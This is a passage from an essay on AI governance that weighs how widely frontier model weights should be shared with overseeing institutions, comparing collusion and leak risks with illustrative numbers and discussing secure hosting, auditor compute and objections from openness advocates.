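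Sharing a model's weights with more institutions makes a conspiracy to abuse the model harder, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose five institutions hold the weights, and each has a 10 percent chance in any year of falling under the control of people who would abuse the model. If these chances are independent, all five would fall in the same year only once in 100,000 years on average. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of letting the weights leak, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does. These numbers are invented, and independence is too generous an assumption, because a president who appoints the heads of several agencies can capture them together. The holders should therefore include some whose leaders the president cannot dismiss, such as courts, state governments or foreign allies.

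Labs can reduce the risk of leaks by letting the institutions use the model on the lab's own servers, but then the lab can cut off the institutions meant to watch it. A copy on an institution's own machines cannot be switched off from outside, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude show, but it is easier to steal. A compromise would be to keep the copies in secure facilities run by someone other than the lab, which is expensive but ordinary practice for other state secrets.

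Besides access to the models, auditors need computing power. An auditor who can run one copy of a model will not keep up with a lab that runs a hundred thousand. A law could require labs to set aside a share of their computing power for the institutions that check them. Anthropic has promised the government some computing power for research, but the company chose the amount, and the recipient is the same government that ordered Fable 5 off the market.

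Openness advocates would object that this scheme gives more insiders access but still excludes everyone else. They would be right about the market, since the law office would still rent its model from one of three companies and would still lose it if officials sent another letter. Publishing the weaker models would address most of that complaint, and the strongest ones could still be shared privately.
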